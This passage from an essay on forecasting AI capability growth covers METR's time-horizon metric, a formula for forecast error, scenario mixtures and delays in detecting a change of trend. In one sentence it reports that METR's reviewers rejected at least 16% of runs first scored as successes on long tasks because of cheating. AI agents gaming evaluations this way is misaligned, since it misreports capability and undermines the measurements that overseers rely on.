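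Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The rough figures for GPT-6 Astra that autumn were 33 to 40 hours, near the top of the January range and far below the revised guess. Extending METR's trend, a doubling every 131 days, from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 45 hours for the end of December. Newer models may have raised the record since, but nobody has measured it well.

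Extrapolating a trend doesn't always give the best forecast. In 2021, nobody could have drawn a useful trend line for MATH, because researchers had tested few models on it and all had scored very low. METR's seven-month trend line erred in the same direction as most of the experts.

Most of these errors were underestimates of AI's abilities. The underestimates since 2024 are not independent, because a single increase in the rate of progress explains many of them. A forecaster who starts from the recent rate has already corrected for that increase, so has less reason to shift new forecasts upwards. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell which methods are reliable.

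### A formula for the width

Other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they extended the recent trend using only the data available by then. They compared over 6,000 such forecasts with what happened.

They treat progress as a random walk with drift. In each period, the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later periods do not undo the shock. The typical forecast error is then

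error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the change in one period, m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of periods ahead. The first term comes from new shocks, whose variances add up over τ periods. The second comes from error in the estimated trend. Its effect on the forecast grows in proportion to τ, so the square of that effect grows with τ².

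For the time horizon, suppose σ is 0.5 doublings a quarter and a forecaster has 12 quarters of data. One year ahead, τ is 4:

0.5 × √(4 + 16/12) = 0.5 × 2.31 = 1.15 doublings

The range extends a factor of 2.2 in either direction. New shocks cause three quarters of the variance and error in the estimated trend causes the rest, so a longer record would narrow the range only a little. Three years ahead, the two sources contribute equally.

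Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because a good year tends to follow another good year. The typical error is therefore about 1.4 times as large as the formula predicts.

| Time ahead | Typical error by the formula | As a factor | Factor if squared errors are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.52 doublings | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.15 doublings | 2.2 | 3.1 |
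| 2 years | 1.83 doublings | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3 years | 2.45 doublings | 5.5 | 11 |

Results should fall within these factors about two thirds of the time. An 80% range is about 1.36 times as wide, measured in doublings. Under the simple formula, that is a factor of 3 either way after one year.

The trends for the 53 technologies also changed, and the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include the effects of those changes. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Their data measure costs rather than abilities, and they kept only technologies that had improved significantly.

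More information about a technology may not narrow the range much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product people had made. The forecasts based on production were only slightly better, and when one kind was far off, the other usually was too.

### How noisy is the time horizon?

METR's published horizons allow a rough estimate of σ. The best horizon at the end of each quarter rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 (GPT-4) to about 17.4 hours in June 2026 (Mythos Preview). The last figure comes from METR's data file, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 13 quarterly changes average 0.63 doublings, with a standard deviation of just under 0.5.

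Most of that spread comes from the early part of the record. The best horizon barely moved for a year after GPT-4, then rose by about one and a half doublings in the second quarter of 2024. Over the next eight quarters, it rose by between about 0.5 and 1 doubling each quarter, and σ was only about 0.2.

With σ at 0.2 and eight quarters of data, the formula gives a one-year error of only a factor of 1.4. That would be reasonable if the conditions of the past two years were certain to last, but METR's 2025 interval was too narrow because it didn't account for changes in the trend. The larger σ comes from a period that includes such a change, so it is better for a forecast based on one trend line.

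It may even be too small. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Their two fitted curves imply a σ of 0.6 or 1.1 doublings a quarter for something that improves as fast as the time horizon. Both values are extrapolations, because the horizon has improved more than twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing, which improved fastest in their data.

### Mixing scenarios

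The formula gives the same result whatever the reason for a change of pace. A forecaster with views on reinforcement learning, chip supply, regulation or AI-assisted research can express them by weighting several scenarios. The weights below are an example, and the doubling times are chosen to put the slower and faster cases the same number of doublings from the middle one.

| Scenario | Weight | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
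|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 30% | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Unchanged | 50% | 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Faster | 20% | 2.7 months | 23-fold | 512-fold |

The results are skewed upward even though the numbers of doublings are symmetrical. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, it reaches 320 hours after a year in the unchanged scenario, about 200 hours less in the slower one, and almost 600 hours more in the faster one. After two years the average growth is 137-fold, more than twice the growth in the unchanged scenario, and three quarters of that average comes from the faster scenario, which has a weight of only 20%. A median and a range therefore describe the forecast better than an average does.

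The range of possible dates extends further after the central forecast than before it. The horizon takes about 8 months to grow from 40 hours to a working month in the unchanged scenario, 5 or 6 in the faster one and 16 or 17 in the slower one. If progress stalled completely, the horizon would never reach a working month.

Each scenario also needs its own scatter. The scenarios already allow for a change of slope, so I use the smaller σ of 0.2, which grows to 0.4 doublings over four quarters. Today's horizon is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.7 doublings implied by METR's interval for Mythos Preview. Analysis choices add to this uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cheating adds more uncertainty; according to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at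 least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The squares of 0.4 and 0.7 add up to roughly the square of 0.8. With this scatter around each scenario, the mixture gives an 80% range of 2.2-fold to 24-fold growth in a year, with a median of about 7-fold. Starting from 40 hours, that means 90 to 980 hours, or roughly two weeks to six months of human work, with a median of seven weeks. The simple formula, centred on a four-month doubling time, gives a similar range of 2.7-fold to 24-fold.

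Changing the weights affects the median more than the width of the range. Someone who expects a slowdown might use weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, which lowers the median to 5-fold and makes the range 1.8-fold to about 17-fold. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about the cause of progress and still make forecasts for next year that mostly overlap.

### How long a change of pace stays hidden

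A forecaster should change the weights when the pace changes, but it takes time to detect a new slope. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months, a new record appears every three months, and each record is typically half a doubling off the trend line. The standard error of the new slope is then 0.5 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared times, in months, from the change to each record. With records at 3, 6 and 9 months, that is 0.5/√126, or 0.045 doublings a month.

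If the doubling time goes from four months to eight, the slope falls by 0.125 doublings a month. That is 2.8 standard errors, above the table's threshold of two. With only the first two records, the difference would have been 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

| New doubling time | Gap from the old line after six months | Records needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.75 doublings below | 3 | 9 months |
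| 6 months | 0.5 doublings below | 4 | 12 months |
| 5 months | 0.3 doublings below | 5 | 15 months |
| 2.7 months | 0.75 doublings above | 3 | 9 months |

These delays are close to a best case because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope and the date of the change, and that errors in successive records are independent. A slowdown would probably also space the records further apart, leaving fewer points to detect it with.

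The speed-up that came with the first reasoning models took longer to confirm. METR noted a possible speed-up in March 2025, but only six data points supported it, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. METR's new task suite confirmed the faster trend in January 2026, 16 months after those models appeared. Forecasters who followed the data closely were no quicker to recognize it. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the project's members shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months only after this confirmation.

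Several observations could show a change sooner:

- No new record for six months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the longest wait for a new ECI record was 104 days.
- Small and cheap models start improving at a different rate. Companies release many of them, so they supply more data points than the record-setters do.
- Unreleased models depart from the public trend. METR's visit to Anthropic gave outsiders some of this information months before the models' release, and regular visits would give more.
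- Research compute grows faster or slower, or reinforcement learning stops gaining a larger share of it. These changes should come before their effects on finished models.
- Agents' success rates on a fixed set of real assignments start rising faster or slower. Partial success counts too.
- Staff report a sudden change in how much AI helps them. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding speed-up went from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Such reports are quick to collect but unreliable, and the update itself discounted the trend because Mythos was unusually strong for its date.

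With this many indicators, one will often look alarming by chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which concrete events should trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. To track the pace itself, a forecaster could write down today the range of scores they expect from the next three record-setting models, and revisit the weights if two of the scores land above that range or two land below it.
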